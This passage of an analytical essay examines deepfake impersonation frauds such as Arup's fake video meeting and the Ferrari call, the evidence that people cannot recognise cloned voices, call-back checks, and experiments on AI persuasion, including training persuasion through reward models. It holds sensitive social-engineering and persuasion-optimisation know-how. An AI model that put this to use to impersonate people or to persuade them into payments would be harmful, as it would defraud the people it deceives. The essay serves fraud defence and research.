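But Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police told reporters in February 2024 that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance and had no dialogue with the victim. The Hong Kong government repeated this in June, after further investigation, and said the material came from public video clips and recordings of the impersonated officer's voice. Chan believed that the fraudsters had downloaded real videos and used AI to add fake voices, according to Tech Monitor. If so, some of the footage the employee saw may have been genuine. The employee's brief introduction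 of himself is consistent with a pre-recorded call, since a recording can include a question followed by a pause.

This conclusion covers only the group meeting, and the investigators haven't published their evidence for it. The fraudsters also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. Police didn't say how the fraudsters produced the one-to-one calls.

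### What the software did and what it didn't

| Part of the fraud | Media software | Knowledge of the company |
|---|---|---|
| First message | None | Who the chief financial officer was, and who in Hong Kong could make payments |
| Video meeting | Several faces and voices, made from public clips | Which head-office staff the employee would recognize |
| Avoiding questions | None | That a subordinate would be reluctant to interrupt |
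| Payment instructions | None | What the office would pay out on an executive's word |

The recording couldn't answer questions, so the fraudsters relied on workplace deference and haste to avoid them. Senior Inspector Tyler Chan told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates seldom interrupt them, and that they claim to be busy and leave before anyone can ask for clarification. The hurry made the meeting feel like one with a real executive and kept the employee from testing whether it was.

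How much the fraudsters knew about Arup is less clear. Police haven't said how the fraudsters chose colleagues the employee would recognize, or whether they knew the office's payment limits. The 15 transfers averaged about HK$13 million each, perhaps to stay under a limit or perhaps only to suit the five receiving accounts. But none of the published details suggests that the fraudsters had studied this particular employee. They seem to have needed the organization chart and a fair idea of how finance staff respond to their superiors.

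Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). Greig spent 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, but the result wasn't very convincing. This suggests why fraudsters in early 2024 might have preferred a recording, which they could prepare and correct in advance. Live face swapping has since become much easier. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a study of defenses against it, describes attacks that need one public photo and a consumer graphics card.

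### The argument that the software was decisive

The best argument for giving the software more credit is that the employee changed his mind. He suspected the first message was fraudulent, but Chan said the employee put his doubts aside because the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he recognized. The message had already used the chief financial officer's name and mentioned a secret transaction, and that hadn't been enough to convince him. Without the fake video, the fraud would quite possibly have ended with that message.

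This seems right about Arup, and it qualifies the weak version of the claim, which assumes ordinary software. The software used in January 2024 was not ordinary, since Hong Kong police had never seen a group meeting of deepfakes before. For a while, fraudsters who could produce such a meeting had an advantage that understanding people better might not have given them.

A much cruder forgery might also have overcome his doubts. In October 2026, a petrochemical company in Singapore received new payment instructions that seemed to come from a business partner. The Independent Singapore's *Scammers use forged company letter to trick Singapore petrochemical firm* (2026) reports that the company noticed a discrepancy in the documents, but sent US$12.8 million after the scammers replied with a forged letter of authorization bearing the partner's signature and stamp. Like Arup's video meeting, the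 letter persuaded a suspicious victim even though it came from the people under suspicion.

An even larger fraud that April may have involved no synthetic media. CNA's *CEO duped in US$36 million business email scam* describes how someone posing as the chairman of a Singapore firm's headquarters called the firm's chief executive on WhatsApp and put him in charge of an acquisition. Within eight days of the call, the firm had transferred US$36.3 million. The police account mentions no deepfake, though the caller may have used a cloned voice.

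### Whether people recognize cloned voices and faces

If listeners could reliably recognize cloned voices, the quality of the cloning software would still limit impersonators. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether listeners can in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only two recordings of each speaker. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips were of the same person, without mentioning that some voices might be synthetic.

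| Pair of clips | Share that the median listener judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two clips of one real person | 100% |
| A real person and that person's clone | 83% |
| Two real people with similar voices | 11% |

The clones therefore passed as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and this wasn't because listeners said "same" to everything.

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This accuracy is of little practical use, because listeners also judged 32.6% of the real voices to be AI-generated. A clone was therefore only 1.9 times as likely as a real voice to be judged AI-generated. If one call in 100 from "the boss" were fake, a call that sounded synthetic would still have less than a 2% chance of being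 fake, and an employee who hung up on every such call would hang up on about a third of the boss's real calls.

The clips averaged about five seconds, and the listeners didn't know the speakers. Someone who has worked with the boss for years might do better, but the listeners were concentrating on the voice, while an employee on the phone is mostly thinking about what the boss wants. Barrington and colleagues also found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted, so they suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. The follow-up couldn't separate the effects of length and spontaneity.

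*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested listeners on the openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. Twenty-two Americans heard 16 clips about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, half read by people and half by AI. They labeled 37.5% correctly. The paper describes this as below chance, but 50% is the wrong benchmark because participants could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. A better measure is the paper's estimate of how well listeners separated the two kinds of voice, which was close to zero.

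This study used stock AI voices that didn't imitate anyone, so it didn't test whether listeners can recognize a particular person. Listeners went wrong partly because many took pauses and filler words like "um" as signs of a human speaker, when the researchers had written these into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The human readers often sounded artificial when reciting these scripted hesitations. Most listeners labeled five of the eight human clips as AI or leaned toward that answer. The nine participants who had taken security-awareness courses made about as many mistakes as everyone else.

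Other experiments had similar results. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that clones could sound as real as recordings of people, although the researchers had removed some of the clues by cutting breaths and hesitations from both. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but didn't help them identify it. For still images of faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies and concludes that untrained people do little better than guess. Results for video are more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite one large study in which people recognized fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time, but the speakers were famous.

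Recognizing a machine isn't always enough, either, as the volunteers who confided in Figueiredo and colleagues' automated caller showed.

### Later cases and how common they are

The method used against Arup still worked two years later. In May 2026, a businessman in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from an account with the photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. CNA's *Man loses S$4.9 million in Strait of Hormuz funding assistance scam* reports that he then received an email requesting urgent funding, with a letter of guarantee bearing the prime minister's forged signature. After signing a non-disclosure agreement, he joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of Wong and other officials. He then got instructions by WhatsApp and transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). The scammers seem to have targeted business people who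 had dealt with government officials before, for whom such a meeting was more plausible.

These cases are famous for their very large losses, but they are a small part of the crime. From January 2025 to February 2026, Singapore police recorded at least ten cases of scammers posing as company executives on WhatsApp, with losses of at least S$13.5 million, according to The Straits Times' *At least $13.5m lost to scammers posing as company execs on WhatsApp*. Only some involved video calls with altered faces. By contrast, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026) reports at least 414 cases of business email compromise since the start of 2026. In one, a commodity trading firm paid US$6.6 million to a false supplier whose email address differed from the real one only in the order of two letters.

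Statistics on deepfake fraud vary enormously depending on what they count. A Hong Kong legislator cited a study showing a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024, and the government replied that the city's police had received three reports of fraud involving deepfakes in total since they began counting them in 2023. One was a 30-minute video meeting in May 2024 with another fake chief financial officer, which cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. A single case can be very costly. The largest fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 was a HK$145 million theft of virtual assets by scammers who used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*.

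The FBI's complaint center received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with reported losses of nearly $893 million. That is about 4% of all losses reported to it that year, and roughly $40,000 per complaint. The figures cover every use of AI that a complaint might mention, including chatbots and fake investment advertisements, not just impersonation. They could be too low, because a victim of a good voice clone may never know that AI was involved, or too high, because some people will blame AI for a call that a human made. They also don't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI.

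### The question about the book

A failed fraud attempt at the carmaker Ferrari in July 2024 began much as the Arup fraud had. According to Bloomberg, an executive got WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A phone call followed in a good imitation of Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The executive grew suspicious, partly because the intonation was slightly mechanical. When the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

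The sound of the voice helped raise the doubt, and the question confirmed it. The impersonator was missing one fact about the relationship between two people, the title. Neither a better voice nor a deeper understanding of the executive's psychology would have provided it, though the latter might have suggested a graceful way to avoid answering.

Families can agree in advance on code words to prove that a distress call is genuine. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, describes a participant whose family did this. She knew older adults who had been targeted by fake emergency calls in relatives' voices. Many of the study's participants could not inspect a picture, so they depend on such checks more than most people do.

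A question about shared knowledge protects only while the answer stays private. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, a criminal with access to the inbox could have looked it up. The caller may also refuse to answer, so the check works only if the employee will treat "I haven't got time for this" as a failure, even when it seems to come from the boss.

### Why call-backs work better than looking closely

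Hong Kong police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head and to watch for distortions. The request would probably have exposed the fake meeting at Arup, because a recording can't respond to it. A live face swap can, so the check then depends on faults in current software. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested random gestures in 108 live sessions with six people and two face-swapping tools, and found that some gestures made detection easier while others helped little or not at all. Fewer gestures will presumably be useful as the tools improve.

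Everything on the screen in a video call comes from the person under suspicion, so a call-back moves the check to a separate channel. The employee ends the conversation and calls the supposed sender on a number already on file. A fraudster would have to control the real person's phone as well to pass that check. Xavier makes this argument for confirming sensitive requests this way.

A call-back gives much stronger evidence than a listener's impression of a voice. Suppose, for illustration, that call-backs give the wrong answer for 1% of genuine requests, because a busy executive forgets making them, and for 1% of fraudulent ones, because the fraudster intercepts the call. A denial would then multiply the odds of fraud by 99 (99% divided by 1%). In the listening test, the impression that a voice was synthetic multiplied them by 1.9.

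The employee has to choose the channel used to check a request. The petrochemical company queried the discrepancy, but the scammers answered. For this reason, Singapore police tell companies to use an independently verified number rather than the contact details in the email thread.

Contact with the real person or company exposed nearly all of these frauds, but only after the money had gone. Arup's employee asked the head office, the Singapore chief executive asked the real chairman, and the businessman asked the real Secretary to the Cabinet. In the two supplier frauds, the genuine partner got in touch. So in at least three of these cases, the victim could reach the real person but did so too late. The cases don't show how often call-backs succeed, because a fraud of this kind can hardly come to light any other way.

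Fraudsters use secrecy to delay the call-back that would check a request. They told Arup's employee about a secret transaction, and the scammers in Singapore made their victims sign non-disclosure agreements to stop them from discussing the project with colleagues. A company can make this tactic much less effective by requiring a call-back for every new account and every large payment. Employees can then make the call without having to detect anything or imply that the boss might be a fraud. Not relying on detection is a considerable advantage, because phishing training does little to improve people's judgment.

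A second approval works on the same principle, but only if the second person checks independently. In another invented example, a fraudulent request gets past one approver 30% of the time. Two approvers checking independently would let through 9%. If the second instead approves 90% of what the first approved, 27% get through, only slightly fewer than with one approver.

This happened in the Singapore case. The chief executive told his chief financial officer to arrange the money, so the instruction really did come from a superior. Calling the chief executive to confirm it would not have exposed the fraud, because he believed the request was real. The finance chief needed to call the chairman instead. At Arup, a second signature from a local colleague might not have helped either, since the fraudsters had deceived other Hong Kong staff as well.

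The evidence for these checks is this reasoning and individual cases, not controlled trials. Determined criminals can get around the checks, for example by taking over the executive's phone number or changing the number in the company's records before making the request. Either would require breaking into another system or deceiving another person.

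## Whether persuasion requires a model of the other person

Calling back to verify a request protects a company however well the fraudster understands its staff. If nobody calls back, the fraudster only has to persuade the employee. Under the strong version of the claim, this requires an accurate model of that particular employee. Experiments on AI persuasion now test the idea fairly directly, but nearly all of them concern politics, charity or invented policies rather than fraud.

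### Three meanings of "modeling people"

"Modeling people" can mean knowing in general what influences them, for example that employees seldom question a superior or that people check less when given a deadline. According to Jones and Bergen, language models can learn this from the persuasive writing and advice on persuasion in their training text.

It can also mean having facts about one individual, such as which suppliers the clerk pays and whom she reports to.

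Planning theory of mind is the skill of noticing what one doesn't know about another person, finding it out, predicting how they would react to various things one might say, and choosing accordingly. In the warehouse fraud, the thief would need it when the clerk asks why the account has changed. The clerk may suspect fraud, or she may only want something to write in the supplier's file. A long reassurance might calm her if she is suspicious but make her suspicious if she isn't.

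A persuader can have facts about the other person without the skill to use them, as the small models in Braunschweig did. A good conversationalist can start with no facts and learn them by asking.

Most tests of theory of mind in language models don't involve planning. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the test-taker predicts where she will look for it. The test-taker can answer correctly by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, and doesn't have to change what Sally believes.

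### A game of selective disclosure

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game that involves planning. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals by deciding which facts to disclose. The persuader can leave facts out but can't misstate them.

In one example, the proposals are three policies on language models. Each can raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of the models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The target wants more of all three but knows only five of the nine effects, and so prefers proposal C. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. To succeed, the persuader must disclose that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, without mentioning that B speeds up development and raises trust.

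Each proposal's score in the table is the number of increases the target knows about minus the number of decreases. The scores use invented values for the effects the example doesn't specify.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five effects, at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
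| All nine effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The target in the original game is a program called the "rational bot", which always picks the highest-scoring proposal and keeps its earlier preference in a tie. Praising proposal A therefore isn't enough to make the bot choose it, and telling the bot everything makes it choose proposal B. The bot answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and rhetoric has no effect on it.

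In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask. A persuader who instead disclosed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that favor B, and the bracket is the chance of then including both facts that the target needs to hear. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

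### What happened when people replaced the bot

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, on three kinds of target. The first was the rational bot, for which the human results came from 124 participants in the 2025 study. The second was paid volunteers who played the target with values the researchers assigned, and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal under those values. The third was volunteers who followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

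| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was good at working out what to say once it knew what the target knew and wanted, but bad at finding that out. In the hidden version, it disclosed 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while humans disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. Humans did no better when they could see what the target knew and wanted, so their difficulty seems to have been in working out what to say. In the 2025 study, an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern as o3.

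Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand beliefs and wishes as causes of behavior, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and things to say. They acknowledge other explanations. The model may have trouble with long plans or with keeping track of what it has learned, and the software that classified each message may have made mistakes. The bot also never volunteers relevant information, as people do in ordinary conversation, so a model trained on such conversations may be poorly prepared for it.

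With human targets, o3's disadvantage disappeared. In the hidden version it succeeded in 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. That lead could be chance (p = 0.10), but o3's rise from 6% against the bot is far too large to be chance. It asked only 0.4 questions per game. The researchers calculated that the rational bot would have accepted the persuader's proposal after 2% of these conversations, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. So neither o3 nor the human persuaders were winning by careful disclosure.

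The volunteers chose sensibly. Across both versions of the game, they made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%. Some volunteers said what they wanted without being asked. Sometimes two proposals looked equally good to a volunteer, who could then do the persuader a favor without losing anything, whereas the bot would have stuck with its earlier preference. Those favors limit what the experiment can show about fraud, because a fraud victim who does the persuader a favor loses money.

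The researchers excluded every game in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't fit their values. That removed 182 of 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of 370 with real ones. In the experiment with real values, it removed 75% of o3's games but only 49% of the human persuaders' games. The targets made those choices before reading any messages, so the persuaders can't have caused this difference. The two groups of targets may have differed from the start.

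The experiment with real values also provides the best evidence for the strong version of the claim. o3 won 17 of 18 games when it could see a target's answers to a few survey questions, compared with 10 of 23 when it couldn't. A few facts about one person may therefore have made a large difference. But with looser exclusion criteria, this improvement was no longer statistically significant, while o3's lead over humans in the version with visible answers still was.

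By late 2026, o3 was several generations old, and a newer model might well ask questions before arguing. The results with human targets should hold up longer, because they show that a persuader can sway people after hardly trying to find out what they know or want, and that doesn't depend on which model is used.

### Why AI out-persuaded champion debaters

A persuader who doesn't understand the listener especially well needs some other advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a human or AI persuader. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders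 moved opinions, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller because it pools the AI results from three experiments.)

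The AI normally answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then made the AI write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

This is good evidence that the lead came from the quantity of text. A persuader with a better understanding of the listener should keep some advantage in short messages, where choosing the right point matters most. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

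The number of claims doesn't explain everything, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made roughly four and a half afterwards. They therefore matched the slowed AI with well under half as many claims. They may have chosen claims that suited the listener better, or simply better claims. The experiment doesn't show which, but the result is consistent with some human advantage in judgment.

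An earlier set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies and collected 76,977 responses on 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies based on understanding the listener did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening without judgment. In election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots that couldn't use facts were also far less persuasive, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

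Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. But in the 2025 experiments, telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive than telling it to use facts.

Knowledge of the subject is therefore a serious alternative to all three kinds of knowledge about people. A model that can produce 37 claims about housing policy doesn't need much information about the reader to persuade them.

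### How much facts about the individual add

The 2025 experiments also tested three methods of personalization. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. The other two used this information and details such as age and party to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that each extra factual claim was associated with 0.30 points of persuasion, so the average gain from personalization was about the same as that associated with one and a half extra claims.

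However, this measures only the value of having personal data in advance. A model without that data could still adapt to the participant's replies. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Some of that gain may have come from adapting, but it may also have come from having room for more facts.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that neither tailoring messages to individuals nor letting them talk with the AI persuaded people much more than one generic message. That agrees with the small estimate for personalization but not with the large one for conversation.

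Other evidence is more favorable to personalization. TechRadar's *Le pedí a ChatGPT que me hiciera cambiar de opinión sobre algo* describes a 2025 study in which personalized AI messages were more persuasive than human-written messages or ordinary AI replies in 64% of cases. But the comparison with human writers changes both the writer and the level of personalization, and the 64% figure doesn't measure how far opinions moved.

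Experiments on conspiracy theories help clarify when personal facts might matter. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,193 Americans. Most of those who talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed first explained why they believed it, and the AI then argued against those reasons. The researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning greatly weakened the effect, but halving the length of its replies or replacing the conversation with a single tailored message did not.

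An answer to someone's reasons can persuade them without much text. This complicates the finding about quantity from the debating experiments, where the AI lost much of its effect when it was slowed. Conspiracy believers may need a reply to only one or two specific points, whereas an opinion on housing policy can rest on many considerations. No condition tested an equally factual message that ignored the person's reasons, so the experiments don't show how much the tailoring contributed.

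Personalization came closer to doubling clicks in phishing. Personal facts probably matter more there than in political persuasion because they determine whether a message concerns the recipient at all. Anyone can follow an argument for a housing policy, but an invoice for a warehouse makes sense only to someone whose company is building one.

### From opinions to actions

All these results measure what people believe, but a fraudster needs people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that changes in belief and action can have different causes. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. The correlations between the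 effects on opinions and on signing were 0.05 and 0.18.

These correlations are imprecise because one experiment compared only 15 conditions and the other only eight. With 15 conditions, a true correlation of 0.5 would still be plausible. The results for information are more convincing. In conditions where participants said they learned more, their opinions changed more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they didn't sign more often. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

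Even so, it raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model combine all the others. Almost any competent approach worked. The researchers suggest the harder part may be getting people to engage in the first place.

In the fourth experiment with expert persuaders, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, about 3.2 times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

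The donation experiment doesn't show whether the AI's advantage also came from the quantity of information, because the researchers didn't run a slowed-down version. They also told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, which isn't the same as supplying facts about an issue. The AI's advantage over the canvassers was larger in how much people gave than in whether they gave at all. The share who gave something was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and that share is the relevant measure for a fraud that asks for a fixed payment.

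### How far the findings carry over to fraud

The clerk in the warehouse example already intends to pay the builder, so the thief only has to get her to use a different account. This makes the fraud more like the petition experiments, where the AI's effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A romance scammer who recommends an investment has a harder task, because the victim usually had no plan to invest.

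Impersonating someone takes away much of the AI's advantage, because a project manager who answered every email within a second with 294 words would look very strange. When the AI wrote at human length and speed, participants rated it as more human by 7.5 points, but it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. This restricted AI is therefore the fair comparison for most impersonation. It still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and it would cost a fraudster far less to employ.

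Presenting many facts may also work badly on someone who can check them. Participants in the political experiments probably knew little about most of the claims they read. The clerk knows her own company, so every extra detail about the warehouse gives her another chance to notice a mistake. The phishing survey found that people became suspicious in this way when details didn't fit.

In other ways, fraud is easier than political persuasion. The effect of persuasion fades, and five to ten months after the debates, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through. A fraudster also never has to disclose a motive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades less when people know that persuasion is its purpose. Costello and colleagues found no such loss when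 they told conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds, so concealment may matter more for some subjects than for others.

Persuasion can have little effect when the whole attempt is concealed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbot conditions. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

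The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, so the weak result may reflect a lack of opportunities more than resistance. The result is evidence against the idea that an AI can easily steer people through small hints, but fraud rarely relies on small hints. The clerk knows that someone is asking her to change an account, but not who. Covert persuasion is closer to the early weeks of a romance scam, although the scammer is trying to build the victim's trust in a person and can bring up any subject.

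In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most of these experiments concern persuasion in Simon's sense. A model that is good at giving reasons may also be good at inventing them, but fraud depends on a lie about who the sender is, which the political experiments didn't test.

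Paid participants also read what the persuader writes, which a stranger may not. A Democratic consulting firm that used AI to text American voters in 2026 got over 35,000 conversations from over 3 million messages, or about 1.2 per hundred (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). The rate per voter would be higher if some voters got several messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the impressive experimental results haven't shown up in the real world at all. A low response rate is a bigger problem for a campaign, which has to move thousands of voters, than for a fraudster, who can profit from a single reply.

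Planning theory of mind may matter most once a target begins to question the story. Moore and colleagues expect humans to have an advantage over a model like o3 with people who weigh each message carefully, because such people respond to arguments that fit what they know and want. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the skill would help little with a clerk who pays without thinking and most with one who writes back, although a clerk that careful is also more likely to call the builder.

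## Learning from people compared with learning from computers

An attacker who can't yet handle a doubtful clerk could try to learn through practice. Programmers and AI models that write code improve this way, by running a program, seeing what fails and trying again. But practicing on people is slower and gives much less information.

A coding agent that makes a mistake usually gets an error message within seconds, often with the location of the faulty line. It can restore the files and try again repeatedly without harming or alerting anyone. The thief who writes to the clerk may get an answer in an hour, next week or never, and if no answer comes, the thief can't tell what went wrong. The thief also can't try a second version on the same clerk as if she had never seen the first. By then she may have warned her colleagues and called the builder.

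Success is also rare, so chance can hide an improvement. A programmer can often find out whether a change fixed a bug by running the program once, but testing a change to an email can take thousands of recipients. If a new version raises the click rate from 10% to 12%, the sender needs about 3,800 recipients per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. If the measure is payments and the success rate is 1.6%, as in the invented example near the start, detecting an improvement of one-fifth takes about 26,000 recipients per version.

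The difference matters for AI because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This works best when a program can do the scoring, as in mathematics and coding, because each attempt then takes few resources and the scores are reliable. Social engineering is harder to train this way because no program can check whether a clerk would have paid a fraudulent invoice.

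### Training models on measured persuasion

However, a large enough campaign is itself an experiment, and advertisers have legally run such experiments for years. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used the results to train a small language model to write ad text. Facebook's advertisers often test several texts for one ad while keeping the picture and audience the same. The researchers used pairs of these texts to train a second model, called a reward model, to prefer the text in each pair that had drawn more clicks. The reward model could then score new ads instantly, without showing them to anyone, and the researchers used its scores to train the language model.

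In 2024, a ten-week trial randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either this model or one trained only to imitate good ads. Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click rate (roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%), though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Better wording may not explain the whole gain, because these advertisers also created more variations of their ads, about 20 each instead of 17, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from.

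Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but these were too rare to train on, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that even clicks are a noisy signal. A fraudster would face the same choice between training on a common outcome that matters little and a rare one that matters a lot.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a better measure in their 2025 political experiments because they asked participants for their opinions before and after each conversation. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be at any point in a conversation. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

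This added 2.3 points to the opinion change produced by two open models from Meta's Llama family. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. One possible reason is that the imitated conversations were all successes, with no failures for comparison.

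The reward model also seems to have learned more than a preference for facts. It led the open models to make 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At the researchers' estimate of 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about a seventh of the gain.

The leading commercial models of the time gained only 0.6 points on average, and one of the two experiments found no gain. The researchers suggest that choosing among these models' drafts helped little because the drafts were too similar. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart, so a developer's ordinary training can matter more than a deliberate attempt to make a model persuasive.

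These experiments show that models can learn from people's reactions, but the reactions were unusually easy to measure. Fewer than 4% of participants dropped out before giving their final opinion, whereas scam victims don't fill in questionnaires and most targets stop replying. A scam compound does have many conversations and knows which ones ended in payment, but the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described drafting replies with ChatGPT, which doesn't require training a model.

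### Practicing on simulated people

An attacker who practiced on a language model playing the target would avoid most of these difficulties. The model answers at once, the attacker can reset it after every failure, and it never reports the attempt to the police. But the practice is useful only if the model reacts as a real person would.

Recent evidence on simulating people with language models is mostly discouraging. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated participants with matched human ones. Their changes of opinion differed significantly unless the researchers gave the simulated participants realistic starting opinions, and even then, finding no significant difference is weaker than finding a close match. Demographic personas, which are commonly used to make simulated people differ from one another, were not a substitute for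 those starting opinions. To simulate the clerk, an attacker would therefore need to know how she already regards a request to change bank details, and the attacker lacks that information.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, is named for another weakness of simulation. A model can't learn what makes real people leave from a simulated target who never breaks off the conversation, and most attempts at fraud end with the target leaving.

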